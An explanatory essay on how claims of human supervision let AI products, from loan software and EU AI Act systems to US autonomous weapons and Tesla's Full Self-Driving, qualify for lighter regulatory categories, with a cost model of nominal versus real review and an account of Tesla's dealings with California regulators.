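# How human-in-the-loop labels let AI systems escape stricter regulatory categories

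## How laws sort AI systems by human involvement

In California, a paying passenger can ride in a Tesla that steers, brakes and changes lanes by itself. Because an employee sits at the wheel, state regulators treat the trip as a chauffeured ride, and Tesla runs the service under a chauffeur permit instead of the permits driverless taxi companies need.

Many other rules also place an AI system in a lighter category, or leave it unregulated, when a person supervises it or makes the final decision. This is sensible in principle, because a person who can catch a machine's mistakes makes it less dangerous, and someone can be held responsible if something goes wrong. But it is much cheaper to write that a person supervises a system than to pay for supervision that works, and a regulator who reads only the paperwork may be unable to tell the difference. The effect of each rule therefore depends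 largely on what it requires of the person and who decides whether the person meets that requirement.

### In the loop and on the loop

Such an arrangement is usually called *human in the loop*, though people use the phrase loosely. In its strict sense, a person must act or approve before the system's output takes effect. For example, a bank has a human in the loop if its software recommends refusing a loan but no refusal goes out until a loan officer signs it. If the software sends the refusals itself while the officer watches and can stop one, the bank has a *human on the loop*.

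*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the human in the loop to a gate and the human on the loop to a switch. The test is, in effect, to remove the person. If no output can then take effect, the person was in the loop, and if outputs keep coming, the person was on the loop at most. The difference can come down to a default setting. The paper discusses an older scale of automation. At one level, the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves, and at the next, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. These levels are only one step apart on the scale, but if a loan officer is away, no refusals go out under the approval rule, while all of them go out under the veto rule.

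A single product can involve humans to different degrees in different functions. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, chooses its own way around traffic unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. Labeling the whole car "human in the loop" would accurately describe its lane changes but not its braking.

Neither phrase implies that the supervision is any good. *Effective oversight* is supervision by someone who can notice the system's errors, has the power to correct them, and does so. *Nominal oversight* exists on paper but rarely changes, or could change, what the system does. A loan officer who signs three hundred refusals an hour provides only nominal oversight, and so does one with plenty of time but no authority to disagree. Even a conscientious reviewer can slide into agreeing with the system,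 because people tend to rely too much on automated suggestions, which psychologists call *automation bias*. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) quotes Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, who told members of the US Congress that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control".

Definitions differ on whether a rubber stamp counts as being in the loop. In 2019, an expert group set up by the European Commission defined the term in its ethics guidelines. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* explains that, under this definition, a human in the loop makes a conscious, active contribution without which the process cannot finish. Baum and Laux count any mandatory sign-off as a gate, however routine, but they don't consider someone who gives it without thinking an overseer. Their definition is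 more useful for reading laws because an inspector can see from a program's design whether it waits for a click. Evidence about the person's conduct, such as whether they thought before clicking, is harder to get, and many rules don't require it.

### Exemption clauses and oversight duties

Laws treat human involvement in two opposite ways. An *exemption clause* takes a system out of a stricter category because of the role a person plays, which leaves the maker with fewer obligations. An *oversight duty* obliges the maker of a system already in a stricter category to provide for human supervision.

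Nominal oversight also has different consequences in the two cases. A firm that neglects an oversight duty breaks a rule, but it must keep records on its product, and the authorities already have reason to inspect the product. If a firm wrongly relies on an exemption clause, it may never have had to create those records, and the authorities may not know there is anything to inspect.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, is easy to misread because it contains both an oversight duty and an exemption clause. Its most heavily regulated category of permitted systems is *high-risk*. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that put such systems on the market, to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 6(3) lets a provider declare that a system on the Act's list of sensitive uses is not high-risk, for example because it only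 prepares material for a human assessment.

Adding a human reviewer does not take recruitment software out of the high-risk category, though a company may think it does. Under Article 14, a high-risk system must already have human oversight, and providing it meets only one of many obligations, alongside risk management, record-keeping and a conformity assessment before sale. As In Principle stresses, Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, whereas members of the public are more likely to assume that the Act guarantees human oversight wherever AI affects people's lives. If a provider uses Article 6(3) to leave the high-risk category on the ground that people make the real decisions, Article 14 no longer requires it to make their supervision workable.

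Baum and Laux classify the oversight that Article 14 requires as an especially demanding on-the-loop arrangement. They define an overseer as someone systematically prepared for the task and able to monitor the system consciously and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. Someone who must click for the process to continue is part of that process and may lack the distance to judge it. They accept that one person may have to do both jobs, and suggest that an independent reviewer then examine the system's overall pattern of decisions. They conclude that a well-run on-the-loop arrangement can protect people better than a person who approves every output.

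That seems right as a point about protection, but the Act does not neatly separate human oversight from required human approval. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, Article 14(5), part of the article on oversight, requires two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it.

### What exemption clauses depend on

Exemption clauses differ in the fact that triggers the lighter treatment. There are four main versions:

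- The role that the maker assigns to the person. On the scale of driving levels from SAE International, an engineering standards body, a car that steers and controls its speed is at Level 2 if a human driver must watch the road throughout, and many laws on automated vehicles apply only above that level.
- The maker's stated intent. US law does not treat certain clinical software as a medical device if, among other criteria, the maker intends doctors to be able to review the basis of its recommendations for themselves.
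- The system's task in the decision. The Article 6(3) filter in the EU AI Act releases systems that do narrow or preparatory work around a human assessment.
- Whether any person took part. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts important decisions about people "based solely on automated processing", so a decision with a human contribution can fall outside it.

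The timing also differs. A carmaker can settle the driving level, a software company the clinical intent, and an AI provider its system's task in a decision before any customer uses the product. Article 22 concerns an actual decision about a specific person, so an investigator can at least ask what the employee did in that case.

Baum and Laux still find Article 22 inadequate. They argue that the test under its wording is whether a human was present in the chain of decision, whereas the test under Article 14 of the AI Act is whether the human was effective. A perfunctory approval could therefore satisfy the wording of Article 22 but not Article 14. This weakness matters more in an exemption clause than elsewhere, because a reviewer who adds nothing to the decision can still remove the protection that applies when there is no reviewer.

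### Intended purpose

Several of these categories depend on the use the maker says a system is meant for, as shown in its labels, instructions and marketing. European law calls this *intended purpose*, and American law calls it *intended use*. Product regulators rely on it because they have to know which rules apply before a product goes on sale. At that point nobody has used the product on a real patient or applicant, so what the maker has written is the best available evidence of how people will use it.

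Under a rule based on intended use, the maker declares the product's category, at least at first. Two companies could sell hospitals identical code, but if one tells doctors to check each suggestion against the patient's record and the other promises that they can skip the check, the two products may fall into different categories.

There are good reasons to accept this. A company cannot control every customer, and it would be harsh if one careless doctor could make a lawful product unlawful. Makers also need to know their obligations while they are designing the product. And the concept does place some limits on makers, since marketing counts as well as the manual. If a brochure promises to save doctors the trouble of checking, it is evidence against a manual that tells them to check.

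A declaration of human involvement predicts what a person will do, whereas a declaration that a drill is for wood describes the drill. A software company that declares that a doctor will review each recommendation does not employ that doctor or control the doctor's workload and training. Its prediction may be sincere and still turn out false, and the company is the party that gains most from the lighter category.

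### Weapons: Directive 3000.09

US military policy also sorts systems by human involvement. Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, dates from 2012 and had its last major revision in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that the directive's categories rest mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, rather than on how sophisticated the technology is. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human action. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can do the same, but an operator watches and can intervene. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches the semi-autonomous class to human in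 the loop and the operator-supervised class to human on the loop.

A defence organisation that wants to develop an autonomous weapon must pass a demanding review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained shortly before the policy's 2023 revision. According to DefenseScoop (2023), the revised policy exempts, among other systems, operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks. It also exempts operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and robotic vehicles, and autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023 and covers fire at equipment, not people. One analyst told the trade publication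 Breaking Defense that this exemption had made armed robots easier to develop.

Supervision is only part of the justification here, since targeting equipment lowers the stakes and the exemption for non-kinetic force does not depend on an operator at all. Where the justification does rely on supervision, a sudden or massed attack leaves an operator very little time to notice an error and stop it.

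These exemptions may soon change. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the revised directive was valid for at most ten years and still let officials waive the senior review in some cases. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June 2026, which put the deadline in early September. On 16 September, Oliverio still described the 2023 directive as the current rule.

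The directive also requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A weapon that skips the senior review is therefore still subject to an oversight duty, unlike an AI system that leaves the high-risk category in Europe. But the duty is loose. According to Just Security, US diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment varies with the circumstances.

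Officials do not always describe the policy accurately. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes one as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". CSIS had already observed that the earlier version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, and that this phrase never appeared in the department's policy. The exemptions for operator-supervised weapons make sense only if some weapons may fire without a human approving it first.

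The categories depend on the operator's role, so the same hardware can belong to more than one. Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and Just Security describes them as able to carry out an entire mission by themselves. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision to strike, which would make the drones semi-autonomous in practice. Just Security reports that doctrine and policy alone determine the category of some other weapons, so a new order could reclassify them without any change to the machine. The boundary is also vague. If an operator selects a particular formation of tanks and the tanks scatter before a drone swarm arrives, it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt them down one by one and still count as semi-autonomous.

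In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. One explanation, from Breaking Defense (2023), is that nobody had proposed a weapon with the mix of high autonomy and lethal potential that triggers the review. The statement is also consistent with developers having kept an operator in their designs partly to avoid it.

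## Why firms claim supervision they do not provide

A developer may keep a person in the design to avoid a stricter regulatory category, intend the supervision to work, and learn only once the system is running how much proper checking costs. The strength of the temptation to claim supervision without providing it depends on a few costs. A simple illustrative model shows how they interact.

### Three options and their costs

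Suppose a system falls into a stricter category unless a person reviews its outputs. The firm can accept the stricter category, which costs *S* a year. It can pay for real review, at *r*. Or it can pay for nominal review, at *n*, and run a yearly chance *p* that someone catches it and imposes a penalty *F*. On average, nominal review then costs *n* + *pF*, and it is the cheapest option when

*n* + *pF* < *S* and *n* + *pF* < *r*

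Suppose a firm handles 100,000 cases a year and pays reviewers €40 an hour. Nominal review, at ten seconds a case, takes about 278 hours and costs about €11,000. Real review, at ten minutes a case, takes about 16,700 hours and costs about €667,000. If complying with the stricter category costs €200,000 (*S*) and being caught costs €1 million (*F*), nominal review has the lowest expected cost while the chance of being caught (*p*) is below about 19%. Above that, the stricter category is cheapest, although nominal review still costs less than real review until *p* reaches about 66%.

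With these numbers, no amount of enforcement would get the firm to provide real review. If inspectors caught a quarter of offenders each year, nominal review would cost €261,000 on average, so the firm would instead move into the stricter category for €200,000, an outcome the public may be quite happy with.

If the stricter category also required the same ten minutes of careful supervision per case, *S* would rise to €867,000. The firm would then choose nominal review until *p* reached 66%, and real review above that. However, the EU AI Act sets no minimum time per case, and a firm may satisfy its oversight duty for much less by having a person monitor the system as a whole.

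The model also assumes that nominal review breaks the rule, which it may not. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the word "avoision" for conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. If an exemption clause requires only that a person take part, a ten-second click satisfies it, and *pF* is zero however many inspectors there are. The firm in the example then saves €189,000 a year with no legal risk.

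### Real figures for the model

The €40 hourly rate comes from the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which rounds up the average labor cost in information services; the rate for doctors would be higher.

The cost of the stricter category is much harder to estimate. For the EU AI Act, the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment put the theoretical maximum at about €10,000 for a company that follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify some systems. When the Commission repeated these figures in 2025, it conceded that there were "no reliable calculations" of compliance costs under the Act as it stood. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the official estimate as 6–10% of the investment in developing a high-risk system and cites an outside study for the Commission that put it at up to 17%. For a system that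 cost €1 million to develop, these estimates range from €60,000 to €170,000.

Much of the disagreement comes from the cost of a quality management system, the documented procedures by which a firm controls design, testing and changes. CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank, estimated that a new one costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The top of that range plus a year's maintenance is about €400,000, the figure that the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, published for a small business and that Yew and colleagues also use. CEPS objected that a firm bears the full cost only if it has no such system already. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left this cost out because most companies making AI already have such a system. Each side may be right about different companies, since a maker of medical devices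 will usually have a quality management system, while a start-up selling recruitment software may well not.

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, gives a more recent estimate for systems already subject to product-safety and quality-management rules: €23,850 to €40,400 per high-risk system. The article attributes this figure to the Commission but names no Commission document, so it is best treated as unconfirmed. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites the German AI Association, an industry body, for a much higher cost of €300,000 a year, most of it for certification.

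The incentive varies widely across these figures. The table below changes only *S* and keeps the other numbers from the example. It spreads the cost of setting up a quality management system over five years and charges the other estimates to a single year. Where those other estimates are one-off costs, the table overstates the incentive.

| Estimate of *S* | Amount | Nominal review is cheapest while *p* is below |
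|---|---|---|
| 2021 official maximum | €10,000 | never cheapest |
| The same, with the highest verification cost | €17,500 | 0.6% |
| Unconfirmed 2026 figure | €23,850–40,400 | 1.3–2.9% |
| New quality management system alone | €110,000–137,400 | 10–13% |
| Illustration above | €200,000 | 19% |
| Industry figure | €300,000 | 29% |

If the lowest estimate is right, even paying staff to click through each case in ten seconds costs more than complying with the Act, so a firm with this caseload has no financial reason to pretend it supervises its system. If the industry figure is right, pretending saves money unless the authorities catch more than a quarter of offenders every year. The companies that complain most about the Act's cost are therefore unintentionally making the case for policing its exemptions closely.

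*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) notes that the AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million for breaches of the high-risk requirements. Using that figure for *F* in the original example lowers the break-even chance from 19% to 1.3%, but it is a maximum, and a typical fine could be far smaller. There seems to be no published estimate of *p*, even though it is the number that regulators can do most to change.

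### Why systems gather just below a threshold

When a system crosses a sharp regulatory threshold, the firm bears the full cost of the stricter category at once, rather than a cost that rises gradually with the system's autonomy. Suppose a firm would gain €80,000 a year, in wages and time, by letting its software send out decisions without waiting for a person to click. If crossing the threshold costs €200,000, the firm keeps the click. Other firms that would gain less than €200,000 do the same, so their products cluster just below the threshold, a pattern that economists who study taxes call *bunching*.

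Manufacturers of physical goods have long designed products to avoid stricter rules. Yew and colleagues recount that Chrysler designed a small 2001 car so that US environmental rules would class it as a light truck, a category with lighter requirements, and that seed producers responded to European rules on genetically modified crops by altering plants with radiation and chemicals, which gave them similar crops that the rules did not cover. These companies had to change a vehicle's design or use another technique, while a software company may need only to add a confirmation button or a sentence in the manual.

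Yew and colleagues call such additions human "veneers". They suggest that a firm might even argue that software that only advises a person has no real autonomy, and so is not an AI system under the EU Act. That argument looks weak, because the Act's definition expressly covers systems that generate recommendations. A firm would probably have a stronger case under one of the exemption clauses.

It is unclear how often firms claim human supervision they do not provide in order to escape stricter rules. Yew and colleagues found little documentation of avoision under the AI Act, which was still new, and relied on precedents from other fields. Even if many products clustered below a regulatory threshold, that would not prove bad faith, because some firms would have kept a person involved without the rule, and others may have added one who does the job well. The evidence would be stronger if confirmation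 steps began to appear in products soon after a rule gave firms a reason to add them, and if the people confirming almost never disagreed with the system.

### Who takes the blame

A firm can benefit from paying a named reviewer even when no exemption is at stake. In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for the way a human operator absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. This protects the system and the people who built it. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) add in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* that a faulty system can stay in use if the operator takes the blame.

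*Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) explains how American law can turn the person in the loop into a "liability shield". Tschider, a law professor, accepts that some products need a person in order to work and that a supervisor may catch malfunctions, and considers both good reasons to include one. But a company may also want a person there to absorb legal liability or reduce its regulatory obligations.

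Claiming that a person supervises a system helps a company use its contracts to avoid liability. The company lists the person's duties in a manual and refers to the manual in its warranty and in the terms that limit its liability. If the system then causes an accident, the company can point to a duty that the person failed to perform. Tesla's manual told drivers to watch the road, keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to act at any moment. When injured drivers or the families of drivers who had died sued, Tesla replied that the driver had caused the crash. According to Tschider, this defense had defeated most such lawsuits by 2024. In 2025, however, a Florida jury found Tesla partly liable for a fatal Autopilot crash.

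Tschider objects that the person in the loop usually knows less about the system than anyone else involved. The company chose the data and design and ran the tests, while the driver relies on a manual. To show that an injured person accepted a risk, a defendant typically has to prove that the person knew of the danger, understood how serious it was and went ahead voluntarily. Someone who cannot tell when or how the software will fail hardly meets those conditions. Courts can also strike down terms that are unconscionable or contrary to public policy, but they rarely do.

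Blaming a human supervisor protects some firms more than others. An employer is generally liable for its employees' mistakes at work, so a bank that blames a loan officer may save its reputation but will probably still have to pay. A company that sells software to the bank is better protected, because the officer is not its employee and the sales contract may require the bank to cover the software company's losses. Carmakers have the same advantage, because the driver supervising the system is their customer, not their employee.

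In the model, shifting blame is a benefit that offsets the cost of review. If a firm expects to pay €50,000 a year in claims and naming a reviewer would shift half of that to someone else, the benefit is €25,000. Ten-second review costs €11,000, so the firm gains €14,000 even without an exemption. Some firms would therefore still pay people to click through reviews if regulators abolished every exemption clause.

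### Why regulators accept the label

Reading a label takes a regulator almost no effort, but checking whether reviewers really review means obtaining records, understanding the cases and perhaps watching people work. EU governments told the European Commission that they were short of money and staff to enforce the AI Act and were competing with private employers for people with the right skills. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to amend the Act, reported that some countries were late in naming the authorities responsible. It estimated that new tasks for the Commission's own AI Office would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff, 15 of them redeployed from other work.

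Another reason is the principle of proportionality, under which obligations should match the risk. It would be wasteful to put a program that sorts letters by date through the same process as one that ranks job applicants. Much of the cost is fixed, so it falls hardest on small companies, as Mills points out. Some would drop a useful product, and the people it would have helped would never know. EU lawmakers gave a similar reason when they amended the Act. Their recital, published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, said that an unclear definition of "safety component" could extend the high-risk category further than the risks justified.

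In 2025 the European Commission proposed that providers who use the Article 6(3) filter should no longer have to register their systems in an EU database, because these systems "do not pose significant risk". That is the provider's own judgment, so the proposal assumes that the label is true. The Commission put the cost of registration at €100 per company, for two and a half hours of work. Assuming that at most 20% of listed systems could use the filter, it estimated the total saving at no more than €148,500 a year, which is less than the firm in the example saves by itself. Inspectors can also use the register to see which companies have claimed an exemption, so it is a very cheap way to raise *p*.

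### When an exemption pays for real review

The best argument for exemption clauses is that they can fund supervision that would not otherwise exist. If every firm owed €200,000 whether or not anyone checked its system's outputs, a firm would have no regulatory reason to hire reviewers unless the rules ordered it to. An exemption lets the firm spend that money on reviewers instead. At €40 an hour, €200,000 buys 5,000 hours of review, enough for three minutes a case for 100,000 cases or half an hour a case for 10,000.

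Three minutes may be enough for a real check. If a program copies figures from a form into a database, a clerk can properly compare the two in seconds. Many supervised tools are this easy to check, or make mistakes that are easy to undo. They pose less risk than a system that acts alone, so exempting them does the public little harm.

In the model, a firm chooses real review when *r* is below both *S* and *n* + *pF*. Suppose a proper check takes two minutes instead of ten. Real review of 100,000 cases then costs about €133,000, less than the stricter category, and the firm will pay for it once *p* exceeds about 12%. Caseload matters as much as checking time. With 10,000 cases and ten-minute checks, real review costs €67,000 and becomes the cheapest option at a *p* of less than 7%. But *r* rises with every case, while *S* may hardly change. Above 30,000 cases a year, ten-minute checks cost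 more than the stricter category, so the firm either has someone sign off without real review or accepts the stricter category. Systems with huge caseloads are also the ones whose errors affect the most people.

Chiodo and colleagues distinguish three roles a firm can give its reviewers. One reviewer can only accept or stop an output, another makes the final choice among several options, and a third works back and forth with the system throughout. They argue that the third role gives a person the most chances to notice and fix problems before the output is final. It also takes the most time, so a firm that wants only the exemption has little reason to choose it.

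A firm may pay for real review even without the threat of inspection if errors would cost it money. In the original example, ten-minute review costs about €6.60 more per case than ten-second review, so it pays for itself if it saves the firm more than that on average. A bank loses money when its software approves a bad loan. When the software refuses a good applicant, the bank loses some interest and may never find out, while the applicant may lose the chance to buy a house. The bank therefore has good reason to check approvals carefully and confirm refusals with a click.

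## The line between driver assistance and automated driving

For cars, the exemption clause relies on SAE International's standard J3016, which engineers wrote to describe their own products. The standard sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, and many laws treat Level 2 and below as driver assistance and Level 3 and above as automated driving.

### The six levels

J3016 starts from the *dynamic driving task*, which is everything a driver does from moment to moment except choose where to go. Someone turning left across traffic notices an oncoming van, judges that it is too close, waits, then steers and accelerates through the next gap. Steering and speed control are the visible part of the task. Noticing the van and deciding to wait are examples of *object and event detection and response*, the standard's term for watching the road and reacting to it.

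*Fallback* is the job of bringing the car to a safe state, such as a stop on the shoulder, when the system fails or meets conditions it cannot handle. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which the maker means the system to work, for example certain streets, speeds or weather. The level then depends on who does what, and where:

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and reacting | Fallback | Conditions |
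|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | – |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Driver, when the system asks | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | All |

Only sustained automation counts, so emergency braking that acts for a second does not lift a car above Level 0.

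A car can move the same way at Level 2 and Level 3, because the difference between the levels is a duty that the maker gives to the driver. A Level 2 car can turn, change lanes and stop at red lights by itself for a whole journey, but the driver, a human on the loop, must watch the road. At Level 3 the system monitors the road, and the driver only has to take over when alerted.

The maker also assigns the level. Under section 8.2 of J3016, a feature's level corresponds to its "production design intent", meaning what the maker wants the finished product to do. This rule makes sense for prototypes, since it would be odd to class a driverless taxi in development as Level 2 whenever a safety driver is on board.

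### From taxonomy to legal threshold

SAE published J3016 as a taxonomy that engineers use to classify systems. It contains no test of whether a system is safe, so a Level 4 car can drive badly.

California law makes the same distinction. The state's vehicle code does not count a car as autonomous if its systems cannot drive "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator". The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also wrote the SAE levels into its testing rules. Under the DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a test car is autonomous if its technology makes it capable of operating at Level 3, 4 or 5.

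Those rules require a company above the threshold to obtain a permit and prove that it could pay $5 million in damages. It must test its cars under controlled conditions before testing them on public roads, train its test drivers and certify them as competent, and report collisions and disengagements (when the car leaves autonomous mode). It may carry members of the public in a test car only if they ride free. None of these requirements apply to a Level 2 car on the same streets.

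### Tesla's letters to the DMV

In late 2020 Tesla began giving selected customers a test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that steers, turns and stops on city streets. Tesla told the DMV in a letter that November that the feature "continues to firmly root the vehicle in SAE Level 2 capability". If that was right, FSD was driver assistance and its users needed no permit.

Widen and Koopman argued in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?* (2021) that the test version was really at Level 3 or 4. Widen is a law professor, and Koopman is an engineer who specializes in autonomous vehicle safety. They made the argument more briefly in JURIST's *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021).

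The argument for classing Tesla's system above Level 2 rests on the design-intent rule. Under Section 8.2, it is incorrect to class a Level 4 feature as Level 2 just because a test driver has to supervise it on the road. The evidence of Tesla's intent is its website, which described a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". A Level 2 driver has to watch and react, so on this argument a system that requires no action must be meant for a higher level. If Tesla expected owners to handle the fallback, the feature would be at Level 3, which is still autonomous under California's rules.

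Tesla had a permit to test autonomous vehicles with a driver, but only employees, contractors and "designees" may do such testing, and a designee drives the manufacturer's car. Tesla's roughly 2,000 testers were customers driving their own cars. In Widen and Koopman's view, these customers were therefore not testing at all, and Tesla had deployed autonomous vehicles to the public without the required permit.

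### What the text supports

J3016 and the DMV's rules both clearly support Widen and Koopman about the safety driver. Under the DMV's rules, the presence of an employee, contractor or designee who monitors the car "shall not affect" whether it is an autonomous test vehicle. Tesla therefore has to show that the finished product is meant for a driver who monitors it, not just that somebody is monitoring the car.

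The evidence on that point is mixed. The website passage that Widen and Koopman quote made unsupervised use depend on billions of miles of experience and on regulatory approval, so Tesla could answer that the driverless version was a later product. A second letter to the DMV, from December 2020, also helps Tesla, because in it the company described the "final release" to the general public as Level 2. The JURIST essay discounts this letter because the letter does not give the level of the test version. But under the design-intent rule a test version takes the level of the finished product, so a statement about the final release bears directly on the test version's level.

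Tesla thus described the finished product differently to its customers and to its regulator. J3016 has no rule for choosing between the two descriptions. Like most product standards, it was also written for products that are eventually finished, whereas Tesla keeps changing a car's software for years after selling it.

Tesla can also argue from the vehicle code, which applies a test based on what a car is capable of, because FSD in 2020 could not drive safely without a person. But this literal reading would exempt every driverless taxi still in development, and the case for exemption would be strongest for the least capable prototypes. The DMV's rules prevent that reading by expressly covering test cars that need continuous supervision.

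A commentary for Stanford CIS (2021), a law and technology center, called the name FSD "very misleading" but accepted that the feature was Level 2 driver assistance, not Level 4 as some other critics of Tesla thought. It also contrasted Tesla, whose customers mainly wanted to get somewhere, with Uber, which had put test cars on the road expressly to develop its technology. Perhaps by then Tesla was also using its customers' trips to test a future product.

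Widen and Koopman are right that supervising a Level 4 prototype does not make it a Level 2 product. Whether FSD was such a prototype depends on what Tesla intended, and most of the evidence of that comes from Tesla. In January 2022, Hawkins reported in The Verge that the DMV was "revisiting" its decision not to regulate the test version of FSD. The department's next major action against Tesla was over the company's advertising.

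### The ruling on "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

Widen and Koopman had warned that if Tesla denied that FSD was meant to drive without a human, it would be admitting that its marketing was misleading. In December 2025 the California DMV adopted an administrative law judge's finding that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading names for driver assistance features, according to the department's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). By then Tesla had already renamed the more advanced product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

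The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in California for 30 days each. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" or have its dealer license suspended. Tesla dropped the word from its California marketing, and in February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend the license.

The DMV's case cited the same "no action required" sentence that Widen and Koopman had used as proof of Level 4 intent. The DMV treated it as a false claim about cars that could not drive themselves at the time "and cannot now". The ruling therefore penalized Tesla for how it described FSD but accepted how it classified the system. A company in this position loses a product name but keeps the exemption, which is probably worth much more.

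### Paid rides on a chauffeur permit

The classification now covers rides for paying passengers. Tesla obtained its chauffeur permit, formally a charter-party permit, from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) in March 2025, according to Electrek (2026), and began offering rides in the San Francisco Bay Area that July. Tesla (2025) told the CPUC that it had completed more than 40,000 rides by the end of October and had used FSD (Supervised) at some point in almost all of them.

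Companies that run driverless taxis, such as Waymo, also need a charter-party permit, along with a DMV permit for the vehicles and the CPUC's authorization to carry passengers in them. Waymo needed both agencies' approval to extend its service to the rest of the Bay Area and much of Southern California. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* that the DMV approved the new areas in 2025, but the CPUC did not do so until August 2026. The burden of the stricter category includes such delays as well as fees and paperwork.

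Tesla avoids these requirements because it classes its software as Level 2, not simply because it puts a driver in the car. The CPUC has separate programs for autonomous vehicles with and without drivers, as the background to its *Track 1A Decision* (2026) explains, and both require authorization. If Waymo put a safety driver at the wheel and sold rides, it would still need its autonomous vehicle permits.

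Tesla's drivers also resemble test drivers, since they are trained staff whose work the company audits. Koopman says a Level 4 test relies on a skilled safety driver, while a Level 2 product has to be acceptably safe with ordinary drivers who grow complacent. By that measure, the Bay Area service resembles a test program. In Tesla's favor, its drivers use the same product it sells to the public, and a trained driver supervising that product is surely no worse than an untrained one.

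The CPUC has accepted Tesla's label. When a podcast host mentioned taking a Tesla "robotaxi" in San Francisco in a March 2026 episode, Pat Tsen, a deputy executive director at the CPUC, replied that "Tesla is not operating an autonomous vehicle service" and compared the ride to one with an Uber driver who happens to use FSD. EVXL's *Tesla's California "Robotaxi" Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* reports that Waymo and Amazon's Zoox must give the CPUC data that Tesla does not have to, including the location of each trip, the miles their vehicles drive, and every occasion when a car is stuck for more than two minutes or needs remote help.

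The public can learn how often a Waymo gets stuck in San Francisco, but it has no comparable figure for how often a Tesla driver has to take over. For a supervised service, the takeover figure would be more useful because it bears directly on whether the human supervision has any effect.

The rules could still change. In August 2025, the CPUC opened a new rulemaking that listed driver assistance systems among its subjects (CPUC, 2025). It later asked companies whether it should restrict Level 2 systems in paid rides or require training, passenger consent or extra insurance. The proposed decision of September 2026 dealt with other matters, such as airport access and exemptions for vehicles without a driver's seat, and left the proceeding open. As of early December 2026, the CPUC had apparently not issued a decision on Level 2 ride services.

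### Tesla's case

Tesla's best argument is that the same Level 2 system should not need special permission once a passenger is paying. Toyota, Ford, BMW and many others sell cars with Level 2 systems, and anyone in California may use one without a permit, including people who drive for Uber or Lyft. In an earlier round of comments, Tesla said that Lyft, a carmakers' alliance and San Francisco's airport agreed that Level 2 cars should be allowed to carry passengers.

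This argument would be stronger if FSD resembled most Level 2 systems. A typical one keeps a car in its lane on a highway and leaves the driver plenty to do. FSD handles nearly the whole trip, so the driver has little to do except watch, which people do badly for long periods. Doubts about drivers' attention had already led Tesla to recall Autopilot in 2023. J3016 puts FSD at the same level as the simpler systems because the driver must watch the road in both cases.

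Tesla also argues that Level 2 systems make driving safer, and Tesla (2026) told the CPUC that a driver using FSD (Supervised) is seven times less likely to have an accident. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal drew on a Reuters investigation to list problems with Tesla's safety statistics. Tesla compared its own crashes in which an air bag inflated with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed, which include many milder ones. It also compared its fairly new cars with the much older American fleet. And it counted a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, although an alarmed driver may switch it off slightly earlier. FSD may still make driving safer, but these figures cannot establish by how much.

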